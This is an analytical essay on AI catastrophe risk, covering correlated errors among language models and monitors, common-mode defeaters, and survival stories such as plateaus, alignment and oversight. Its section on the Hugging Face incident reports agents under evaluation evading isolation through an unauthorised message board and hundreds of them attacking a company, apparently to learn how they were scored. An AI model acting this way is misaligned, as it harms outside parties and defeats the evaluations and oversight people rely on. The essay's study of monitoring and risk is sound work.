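In Dung's multipolar survival story, many superhuman AIs keep one another in check. This could work even if all of them were misaligned and some were outside anyone's control. He thinks a similar balance may explain why no human has caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is able to cause one, and a large group of people who wanted to kill or permanently suppress everyone else would find it hard to organise.

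Some sceptics go further and argue that misaligned systems with different goals would be natural enemies. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips can't share it with one that wants to fill it with pencils, so each has a strong reason to stop the other.

Dung's story depends on AI systems finding it as hard to organise as people do. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and could then win if they coordinated. Copies of one model might coordinate much more easily than strangers with different interests. A balance of power between misaligned systems would also protect them from one another but not necessarily protect people, much as rivalry between human nations hasn't done much for other species. If the AIs kept any one of them from taking over but together gradually pushed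 people aside, the result could still be an existential catastrophe.

### One failure or ten

Suppose that there are 100 equally powerful AI systems, and that each has a 1% chance of trying to seize power. In one version of this world, a single rogue can defeat everyone else. In another, the remaining systems can hold off as many as nine rogues, so a catastrophe takes at least ten. The chance of catastrophe depends on whether the systems go wrong separately:

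| How the systems go wrong | If one is enough | If it takes ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 63.4% | 0.000008% |
| A 5% chance of a common flaw, which gives each system a 20% chance of going rogue | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All together or not at all | 1% | 1% |

In the top row, the risk depends heavily on how many rogues are needed. If it takes ten, the chance of catastrophe is about one in 13 million. In the other two rows, the number needed makes almost no difference, because one cause produces many rogues together. Linked failures therefore make catastrophe less likely than independent failures do if one rogue is enough, and more likely if many are needed.

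Catastrophe is more likely in the middle row than in the bottom one, although each system has the same average risk of going wrong. Only 10 rogue systems are needed, so a flaw that makes about 20 go wrong does the same damage as one that affects all 100, and it can occur five times as often for the same average risk. But if catastrophe took 30 rogue systems, the figure in the middle row would fall to about 0.06%, because such a flaw would rarely affect that many.

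The same issue arises for people who expect most AI to be misaligned. *The Polarity Problem* compares a single superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned to a large population of superintelligences, 10% of which are aligned. It concludes that the population would probably be better for humanity because some of its members would be on our side. But a large population would reliably contain that 10% only if each system's goals turned out independently. If the same training produced them all, there might be a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, which is no better than relying on one. Even if their goals were independent, the aligned tenth would have to be able to protect people from the rest.

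### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure whether today's models get the same questions wrong, though nobody can yet measure whether powerful AI systems would turn on people together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. For 349 models and a different set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

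Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the hope that better models will catch one another's faults, though models may also agree because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied what kind of variety makes models fail separately. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' responses together. The more patterns two models share, the more space this saves. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions, allowing for tempting answers by checking how often other models chose them.

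The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for overlap and the pairs with the least similar scored 0.086, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible. Differences in the meaning of the responses had almost no effect on the overlap. So choosing models that work differently might halve the overlap between their mistakes but wouldn't eliminate it, and choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee even that reduction.

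Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much stronger link in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. But Spiro measured each error as forecast minus outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates how much the models have in common.

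### When every model fails at once

Comparing models in pairs also leaves out whether all of them ever fail together. Imagine three AI monitors, A, B and C, watching for four equally common kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Monitors that miss it in one world | Monitors that miss it in another world |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B and C | None |
| Second | A | A and B |
| Third | B | A and C |
| Fourth | C | B and C |

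In both worlds, each monitor misses half of all attacks and each pair misses a quarter, as independent monitors would. But a quarter of attacks get past all three monitors in one world, and none do in the other.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that comparisons between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together, and then measures this for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%, while an estimate based on correlations between pairs was 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But if the models had failed independently, and each had missed half of the problems, all 67 would have been wrong on only about one problem in 150 billion billion. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have got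 those 17 right.

Some models fail separately. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of eight models over 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by one model tend to fail on the same inputs, and that stronger models fail in more distinct ways. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that better models are more alike. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong and checked whether they chose the same wrong answer.

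Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such measurement depends on what one means by independent. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models looked slightly less alike than chance would predict.

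However, they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they examined only OpenAI's models, their method treated questions that these models tended to get wrong as hard, so the models looked unrelated. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement.

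A situation so difficult that every model misjudges it is as dangerous as a flaw that they all share. The cause of a shared failure does affect the remedy, since a monitor from another company might catch a flaw specific to one company's models, but it wouldn't help in a situation that every model misjudges.

All of these studies also measure unintended mistakes, such as wrong answers to chemistry questions, while the danger comes from goals. Spiro suggests that models resemble one another because they learn from much the same text and go through similar training on human feedback. Both could also give models similar goals, but tests of mathematics or forecasting can't show whether they do.

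### The Hugging Face incident

There is now one large example of AI agents misbehaving together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on their investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which included a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal its answers.

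OpenAI could redact parts of the report, but the investigators say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator called the incident a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

The risks from the 1,200 agents were far from independent. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out of the attack didn't prevent it, and it lasted several days. This counts against the hope that many copies of similar systems will keep one another in check. It is weaker evidence about systems from rival companies, because these agents came from one developer, were working on the same kind of task and had found a way to communicate.

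The incident is also relevant to Barak's view that today's models usually misbehave in ways related to their tasks. He argues from this that AI can monitor itself, because a model doing a task and a model checking it have different instructions and so no common aim to collude over. The agents' apparent motive fits his description, since it was closely related to their evaluation. But hundreds of them cooperated in an attack on a real company, so this limited kind of misbehaviour can still be serious. The incident doesn't test his claim about monitors, because the agents that cooperated had similar tasks.

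### Counting separate systems

The number of AI systems in the world can therefore be misleading. If a thousand companies all rely on the same model, their systems may be closer to one system than to a thousand. Suppose that the 100 systems in the earlier example are 20 copies each of five models, and that each model has a separate 1% chance of being misaligned in a way that makes all its copies go rogue. A catastrophe still takes ten rogue systems, but one misaligned model is now enough to produce 20. The risk rises from one in 13 million to 4.9%.

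This also affects which systems people should choose as monitors. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize safety techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest over more reliable ones that fail in the same circumstances. Suppose that two monitors each miss 5% of attacks, but are so alike that 4% of attacks get past both. Replacing one of them with a worse monitor that misses 20% of attacks, independently of the first, would let only 1% through. A company that simply bought the two best monitors would let through four times as many attacks. If Kim and colleagues are right that the most accurate models share the most errors, companies will often make this mistake.

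## What would block every route at once?

Shared causes can also work in humanity's favour. If AI stopped improving for good before it became dangerous, nobody could build the systems that nearly all of the routes need. A single fact or event that would block every route at once is a *common-mode defeater*, and it limits how far a long list of routes can raise the risk:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le 1 - P(\text{something blocks every route})$$

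Suppose there is a 40% chance that something blocks every route to catastrophe. Catastrophe is then possible only in the other 60% of futures, so its probability can't be above 60%, however many routes there are. Four routes at 50% each would give a 94% chance if they were independent, but they aren't independent if one thing can block them all.

The total depends on what the 50% figures mean. If they are averages over all futures, each route must have an 83% chance in the futures without a defeater, and the total is just under 60%. If the forecaster assumed there was no defeater, the total is 60% × 94%, or about 56%.

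The limit is higher if a defeater works imperfectly. If one in ten of the blocked futures still ended in catastrophe, the limit would be 64%. Soares puts the risk of ruin above 90%, so he must think the combined chance of all possible defeaters is below 10%.

### Four survival stories

The survival stories that Dung uses for his upper bound are a good place to look for defeaters. Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of the premises is false:

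- *Technical plateau.* The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight.* Some extremely powerful AI does have such a reason, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

They compare the stories to four biased coins that humanity tosses in turn. If any coin lands heads, humanity survives, and it needs the next coin only if the last one landed tails. That is why they multiply the conditional chances of failure:

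$$P(T \text{ fails})\times P(C \text{ fails}\mid T \text{ fails})\times P(A \text{ fails}\mid T, C \text{ fail})\times P(O \text{ fails}\mid T, C, A \text{ fail})$$

Here $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ stand for the four stories in order. Cappelen and colleagues don't commit themselves to one set of numbers. They invent several characters and work out what each should believe. They provide every column of this table except the last, which follows from the chances of the two plateaus:

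| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity | Neither plateau happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 72% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 66.5% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

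Fairly ordinary disagreements about each story lead to much larger disagreements about the chance of destruction. The strong optimist gives every story nine times the chance the pessimist does, and so puts the chance of destruction 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues apply that figure to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three. Someone who gives each story between a 5% and 25% chance gets a chance of destruction between 32% and 81%. They give 24% for the lower end, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32.

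They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% would still need to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would succeed without one to get below that figure. Their conclusion depends on their judgement that the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable.

### Which candidates block every route

Of the four stories, only the two plateaus come close to blocking every route at once. Two candidates outside them are also worth testing. AI might spread slowly through a society with strong institutions, or one trusted power might use AI to police everyone else.

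| Candidate | What it would block | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | All four routes, if it comes early enough | A war over an AI race that nobody can win |
| Cultural plateau | All four routes, while everybody obeys the ban | Misuse of models already released, and abuse of the power to enforce the ban |
| Alignment | Misalignment | Competition, misuse and gradual erosion |
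| Oversight | Misalignment and some misuse | Competition, gradual erosion and misuse by the overseers |
| Slow adoption and strong institutions | Much of gradual erosion, and some of the other routes | Attackers, who don't have to wait |
| One trusted power | Competition, and misuse by everyone else | Misalignment or misuse of its own AI |

A technical plateau would have to come early to block every route. Cappelen and colleagues define a plateau as AI never becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by itself or by helping terrorists. AI that stalled at about human ability might not meet this standard, because, as they point out, millions of human-level AIs in control of much of the economy and many weapons could still be a threat. Gradual erosion would also remain possible, since a machine doesn't have to be better than people at everything to take their jobs.

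Alignment covers much less. In the survival story, AI doesn't need to be good, and it might care only about mathematics or leave to explore space. But companies are trying to build AI that does what its users want, and success would leave the other three routes open. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that a future where AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI was aligned.

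So a low risk from misaligned AI doesn't guarantee a low total. The moderate optimist expects no plateau in 25% of futures and destruction in 6.25%, which leaves 18.75% in which alignment or oversight works. If the other three routes together had a 20% chance of causing catastrophe in those futures, they would add 3.75 percentage points, for a total of 10%. The alignment fan's total would rise from 21.6% to 31.7%. These additions would be too large if AI already had to refuse orders to destroy humanity to count as aligned in the estimates.

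### Signs of a technical plateau

A technical plateau looks less likely after the progress of 2026. Barak notes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that by July an OpenAI model had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, a claim in geometry that had stood for 80 years. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that people might soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well informed but not neutral.

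Narayanan is less impressed by the prospect of AI improving itself. He notes that the phrase could describe a program that automatically tries small changes and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have had for years, or a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects early gains mainly in things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency. He also argues that many limits lie outside the laboratory. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials before it could cure a disease, and chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead.

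These limits are real, but many of them slow down benefits more than catastrophes. Somebody releasing a pathogen doesn't need a clinical trial.

Other sceptics argue that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. Human brains exist, so no law of nature rules out human-level intelligence. A permanent plateau below that level would therefore need an obstacle that nobody ever overcomes, which is much less plausible than a twenty-year stall.

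### Signs of a ban

For a lasting ban, decision-makers would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with their rivals. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: people might reach agreement through debate, as they did about slavery; advanced AI might persuade them; or an accident might frighten them.

Belief in the danger has spread, at least among developers. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei in 2024 saying that there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph". By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. But Trump's rejection of the idea and suspicion in the Chinese press suggest that the other two conditions are far from met.

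An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could have avoided it by adjusting the system. AI agents clearly carried out the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, but it did little damage compared with a catastrophe, and it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI could redesign. The promises made in September to admit independent evaluators fall far short of a ban.

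Other technologies provide mixed evidence. The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of the airship, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. Yet cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments haven't banned cars or the devices that pollute.

Enforcement would depend on whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the bottleneck that makes nuclear weapons possible to control. The basic techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. Cappelen and colleagues point instead to the chips used to train large models, which are specialised, scarce and very difficult to make. Governments could monitor these chips or stop their production.

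Both views can be partly right. Control over chips could hold back the next generation of models, but it couldn't remove copies of existing models that people have already downloaded. It would also weaken if somebody found a much cheaper way to train AI.

A pause is easier to agree on than a permanent ban, but Barak points out that people use the word for different things. A pause might stop the training of larger models, all research that improves capabilities, or the spread of existing products. Companies that stopped training but kept selling might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. Inspectors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Barak still wants a verified pause to be an option. A voluntary promise is weaker than any of these arrangements, because a company can drop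 it when a rival catches up.

### Slow adoption and strong institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal technology", though they expect it to bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. *AI as Normal Technology* uses a theory of how inventions spread to divide the process into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation.

Adaptation is the slowest. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them arrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation that takes decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really begun even in software engineering, where people had adopted AI unusually quickly.

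His team's measurements also help explain the delay. They tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes, recognising one's own mistakes and failing in ways that people can repair. A company can't easily hand a process over to an agent that succeeds 70% of the time if nobody can predict when it will fail.

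In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that economic growth has been average and unemployment below 5%. This is good evidence that AI hadn't yet made most people's work worthless, but weaker evidence about the future. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make the technology normal. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

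Slow adoption also wouldn't block every route if the framework is right. Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. A company can use its newest model for its own research almost immediately, so a misaligned model could do damage there long before hospitals and banks adopted it.

Against misuse, they rely on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders used them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing. Against biological attacks, governments could track access to dangerous materials. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds in a guide to their ideas that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks.

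Resilience has the advantage of not depending on a single safeguard. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments rely only on restricting access to AI, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo all of that protection at once. Resilience can lower the risk from several routes without completely blocking any of them.

But it needs governments that can pass laws, fund defences and coordinate many organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides of their debate support. This candidate depends on both slow adoption and strong institutions, and in 2026 there was some evidence of slow adoption but little of strong institutions.

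### One power that polices the rest

A government or company with a decisive lead in AI could stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. Yudkowsky's pivotal act and Nielsen's organisation with total dominance are versions of this. Such control would end AI races and could stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons.

A power able to block every route could itself cause a catastrophe, since its AI could be misaligned or its leaders could become dictators. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a power arises and, if it does, a 30% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. It would then block every route safely in 14% of futures and cause a catastrophe in 6%.

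Whether a guardian is worth the risk depends on how likely catastrophe is without one. Someone who puts that probability at 90% might accept a 30% chance that the guardian turns out badly, but someone who puts it at 10% should refuse.

Cappelen and colleagues count a loss of autonomy as destruction, because people could no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a loss of political control to AI if people remain free in their personal lives. On a broader definition, either loss would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. A benevolent guardian that took political control could therefore save humanity on their definition and still cause an existential catastrophe on the broader one.

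Barak would not call a future good if a small unelected group controlled humanity, even if people were materially well off. He also doubts that well-behaved AI could stop such a group from seizing power. An AI working on classified tasks would see too little of the wider situation to know what it was helping with, and he doesn't want AI to be free to leak secrets or disobey. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens so they can oversee the government. This would make a guardian less dangerous, but it would also deny it a monopoly on strong AI.

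No country or company seems to have the necessary lead now, if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that rivals can catch up within months. AI that rapidly improved itself could change that.

### How long a block must last

Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, but none of their examples of people learning from accidents has held back a technology for a thousand years. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of collapsing would have to be about 0.07%.

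Oversight has a similar problem. Even if safety methods usually keep up with AI, Cappelen and colleagues expect occasional periods when a new ability appears before anyone can control it. One such period every ten years, each with a 2% chance of destroying humanity, would add up to a risk of about 87% over a thousand years. They also expect developers to respond to safe AI by making it more powerful, so making AI safe would never put an end to these periods.

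A temporary block limits the chance of catastrophe only while it lasts. In the example of four routes that seemed to give 94%, if the 40% chance is of a ban that lasts only until 2050, the chance of catastrophe before 2050 is still at most 60%. But if the same dangers returned afterwards, the chance that catastrophe ever happens would be 94% again. If people used the delay to halve the total danger, it would be 75%.

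A ban can therefore do a lot of good without lasting for thousands of years, if people use the time. Barak thinks the most convincing reason for a pause is to let safety research catch up. He is less sure that governments would use the time well, since they reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change. Delay can also make a later ban harder, because as people build AI into their work and private lives, they have more to lose by giving it up.

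### Svarc's defence of alignment

Cappelen and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that alignment will save humanity. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* accepts their framework but argues that none of the reasons is a significant challenge.

The first is that AI workers will promote the interests of some people over others, so their goals will conflict with human goals. Svarc replies that countries do this too, and we don't conclude from that alone that they will destroy humanity. A convincing argument would need to explain how the conflict becomes fatal, for instance by describing the weapons and the people in charge of them.

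The second reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Svarc says we can't infer from this how much power an AI will seek, or what it will give up to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his best interests. Destruction follows only if seeking power is the best way to achieve a wide range of goals even when it destroys humanity, and Cappelen and colleagues don't defend that stronger claim.

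The third is that present methods, especially human feedback, are poor. Svarc finds Cappelen and colleagues' evidence for this thin. One of their sources describes AI systems that learned the wrong goal, but its researchers designed many of the examples to show the problem and warned that the examples reveal little about how common it is. In one example, the model's fault was asking an unnecessary question before doing a sum. The other source is a DeepMind list of nearly 100 failures, half of which are older than the technique that Cappelen and colleagues criticise.

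The last reason is that developers will replace harmless but useless AI with something they can exploit. Svarc agrees, but says developers have an even stronger incentive to avoid AI that wants to destroy humanity.

Svarc is right that conflict and a desire for power don't imply destruction. His reply about incentives is weaker, because developers can select only against the faults they notice, and the main worry about misalignment is that a dangerous AI might hide its goals. He also argues only that Cappelen and colleagues haven't ruled out high confidence in alignment, not that alignment is likely.

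Even if Svarc were entirely right, the effect on the total risk would be limited. If the moderate optimist raised the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the chance of destruction by misaligned AI would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. With the same 20% risk from the other three routes, the total would fall from 10% to 6%.

### Whether the layers fail separately

In the published version of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to each survival story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others, so refuting one challenge would not affect the rest.

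That seems too strong. They admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because both need near-perfect reliability from fallible people and tools, and because an AI in conflict with humanity is harder both to align and to control. Competition also appears in three of the four stories. It stops countries from agreeing to a ban, makes developers discard AI that is safe but not useful, and pushes them to make a well-controlled system more powerful. Svarc notices part of this overlap when he suggests that the argument about replacing harmless AI belongs under cultural plateau.

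A technical plateau is the block most separate from the others, since technical limits don't depend on whether developers are racing. But the boundary is blurred because progress also depends on money and talent, and Cappelen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a stall caused by a lack of funding is technical or cultural.

Overlap doesn't make their formula wrong, because each figure is supposed to be conditional on the earlier layers having failed, but it's easy to forget this when choosing the figures. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a technical plateau and, independently, a 50% chance of an intense race. With a race, a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 20% chance of working. Without one, each has an 80% chance. Every layer then works half the time on average, and multiplying four 50% chances of failure gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. The true figure is 13%. Once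 a ban has failed, a race is more likely to be under way, so alignment has only a 32% chance of working, and if that fails too, oversight has about a 24% chance.

Success in one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is frightened enough to ban more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. Without the measure, the loss of the city might have led the survivors to agree to a ban.

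They recognise that preventing an accident may barely affect the chance of a ban, and that it saves the people the accident would have killed. Relying on accidents to bring about a ban would also be reckless, since the first large one might be too large to recover from. They suggest a near miss might be enough to produce a ban. If so, developers could prevent the accident and publish the evidence of how close it came.

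## What is it worth to block one route?

Few people can halt AI progress everywhere. An alignment researcher, or an official who screens orders for synthetic DNA, can hope to block one route at most. If several others stay open, that work may seem pointless.

### Futures in which only one route is open

Blocking a route saves humanity only in futures where that route is open and all the others are shut. If a second route is open too, the catastrophe still happens. So the value of blocking route A, measured as the fall in the total probability of catastrophe, is

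$$P(A \text{ open}) \times P(\text{all others shut} \mid A \text{ open})$$

This holds as long as blocking A leaves the other routes as they were. If the routes are independent, subtracting the total after the block from the total before it gives the same answer:

$$\left[1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i)\right]-\left[1-\prod_{i\neq A}(1-p_i)\right]=p_A\prod_{i\neq A}(1-p_i)$$

With four routes at 10% each, blocking one is worth 10% × 0.9³, or about 7.3 percentage points. The next table shows the total risk as people block one route after another:

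| Chance of each route | None blocked | One blocked | Two blocked | Three blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4% | 27.1% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 93.75% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the bottom row, blocking the first route lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points and blocking the last one lowers it by 90. Each blocked route makes blocking the next one more valuable. Someone who thinks the world is like the bottom row should therefore care a lot about what other groups are doing. A group that blocks one route achieves almost nothing if the other three stay open, but a great deal if other groups are going to block those three.

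Blocking a route can become less valuable as that route becomes more likely, if the other routes become more likely too. With four independent and equally likely routes, blocking one reduces the total risk of catastrophe most when each has a 25% chance of causing it. The total risk then falls from 68.4% to 57.8%.

If the routes exclude one another, blocking a 10% route lowers the total risk by the full 10 percentage points, since no other route could have opened in the same future. If they always open together, blocking one doesn't lower the risk at all. Moderate dependence has a much smaller effect than either extreme. In the earlier example, where a race has an even chance of happening and raises each route's probability from 5% to 15%, blocking one route lowers the risk by about 6.7 points, compared with 7.3 if the routes are independent.

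### What a cure for cancer would achieve

Demographers have faced a similar question about disease. In the 1970s cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, found that at the death rates of American men in 1964, eliminating cancer would add about 2.3 years to life expectancy, or 3%. He rejected two simpler answers, that deaths would fall by 18% and that they wouldn't fall at all because everybody dies of something.

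The first answer is nearly right in the short run. If a cure saved 30,000 people in one month, only about 24 of them would die of something else before the month was over. But the survivors would later reach the ages at which heart disease is common. A cure's benefit depends on how long people live before the next cause kills them, which is why ending deaths in childbirth lengthened lives so much. The remaining causes are concentrated in old age. At 1930 rates, cutting deaths from every cause by 1% would have raised American men's life expectancy by 0.33%. By 1964, the same cut would have raised it by only 0.21%.

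The same reasoning applies to AI if the routes are likely to open within a few years of one another. Blocking misalignment would then protect humanity only until the next route opened.

Keyfitz had to assume that the causes of death were independent. He treated his figures as upper limits because he thought that people saved from cancer would probably be more susceptible than average to other diseases. He argued that if cancer and heart disease are both just forms of ageing, medicine should attack ageing itself. A race between developers might similarly be a shared cause of the AI routes.

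The parallel fails in important ways. A cure can only postpone death, whereas blocking a route to AI catastrophe can prevent one for good. The danger from disease also rises steeply with age, while the danger from AI could fall as people learn to control it. And curing cancer doesn't make heart disease worse, but making AI more obedient may make it easier to misuse.

### Measures that act on several routes

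Some people conclude that it's better to weaken several routes than to close one, and the numbers often support this. In the race example, blocking one route completely lowers the total by 6.7 points, but preventing the race lowers it by 14.7 points, from 33.2% to 18.5%, even though all four routes stay open. Broad measures have their greatest advantage when every route is likely. With four independent routes at 90%, cutting each by a quarter lowers the total to 98.9%, while closing one lowers it only to 99.9%.

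Barak thinks a few measures would help in most of the bad scenarios he describes:

- *Safety research.* Besides preventing a loss of control, it would let governments and the bodies that oversee them rely on the AI they use.
- *Resilience.* Better cybersecurity, early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment would limit the damage from attacks. The last three would also help in natural pandemics.
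- *Law and oversight.* Legislators would update the laws that stop governments from spying on people or seizing power, and overseers would get strong AI of their own.
- *AI that monitors AI.* Automated monitors could look for people trying to make weapons, under strict rules about what to report and how long to keep data, without any person reading private conversations.
- *Shared gains.* The growth that AI brings could pay for a larger social safety net, which would make a "hot mess" less likely.
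- *Gradual public release.* Wide access to each new generation of models has spread the benefits and taught people about the risks.

Resilience belongs most clearly on the list, because a hospital with secure computers is safer from both criminals and a misaligned AI. Gradual release has the weakest case for inclusion, since it also gives attackers strong models, though monitoring might deter some of them. None of the six deals directly with rivalry between states.

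Sienicki and Sienicki do include international coordination, which they say would support evaluation, monitoring, incident response and recovery. They also want societies to prepare for recovery with backup communications and ways of running essential services without AI. These preparations would help after any disaster that left survivors, whatever the route, but they would do less about gradual erosion. For that, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend maintaining human expertise and making sure that people can take back the decisions they delegate.

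### Blocking the earliest route first

Another conclusion is that people should deal with the routes in the order they are likely to open. Barak takes this approach to biological weapons. He doesn't expect restrictions on what models will say to work forever, because open-source models keep improving, but he thinks the restrictions can "buy time" to build other defences. Cappelen and colleagues make a more pessimistic version of the point in a footnote, where they say that if all four of their survival stories are going to fail, people should at least try to delay the end.

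Blocking a later route can be worth more than blocking the earliest one. In the earlier example, misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in the 2030s, and misalignment has a 50% chance in the 2040s if humanity gets that far. The total risk is 60%. Blocking misuse lowers it to 50%, and blocking misalignment lowers it to 20%.

The case for tackling the routes in the order they become dangerous is stronger if the same people can work on both in turn. Suppose a team needs five years to close either route, and misuse becomes dangerous in five years and misalignment in ten. If the team starts with misuse, it closes both in time. If it starts with misalignment, misuse stays open for five years after it becomes dangerous. But a job that takes much longer may have to start first, even if its deadline is later. If Soares is right that much of the alignment work must be done before there is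 an AGI to study, that work can't wait until misuse is under control.

### Counting in odds

Yudkowsky thinks survival is so unlikely that percentages are discouraging, because doubling a tiny chance leaves it tiny. In 2022 he proposed judging work by how much it raises the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, and each doubling of them counts as one bit. For four independent routes, blocking one has these effects:

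| Chance of each route | Odds of survival before | Odds after | Gain in bits | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.5 | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 1 to 15 | 1 to 7 | 1.1 | 6.25 points |
| 90% | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 999 | 3.3 | 0.09 points |

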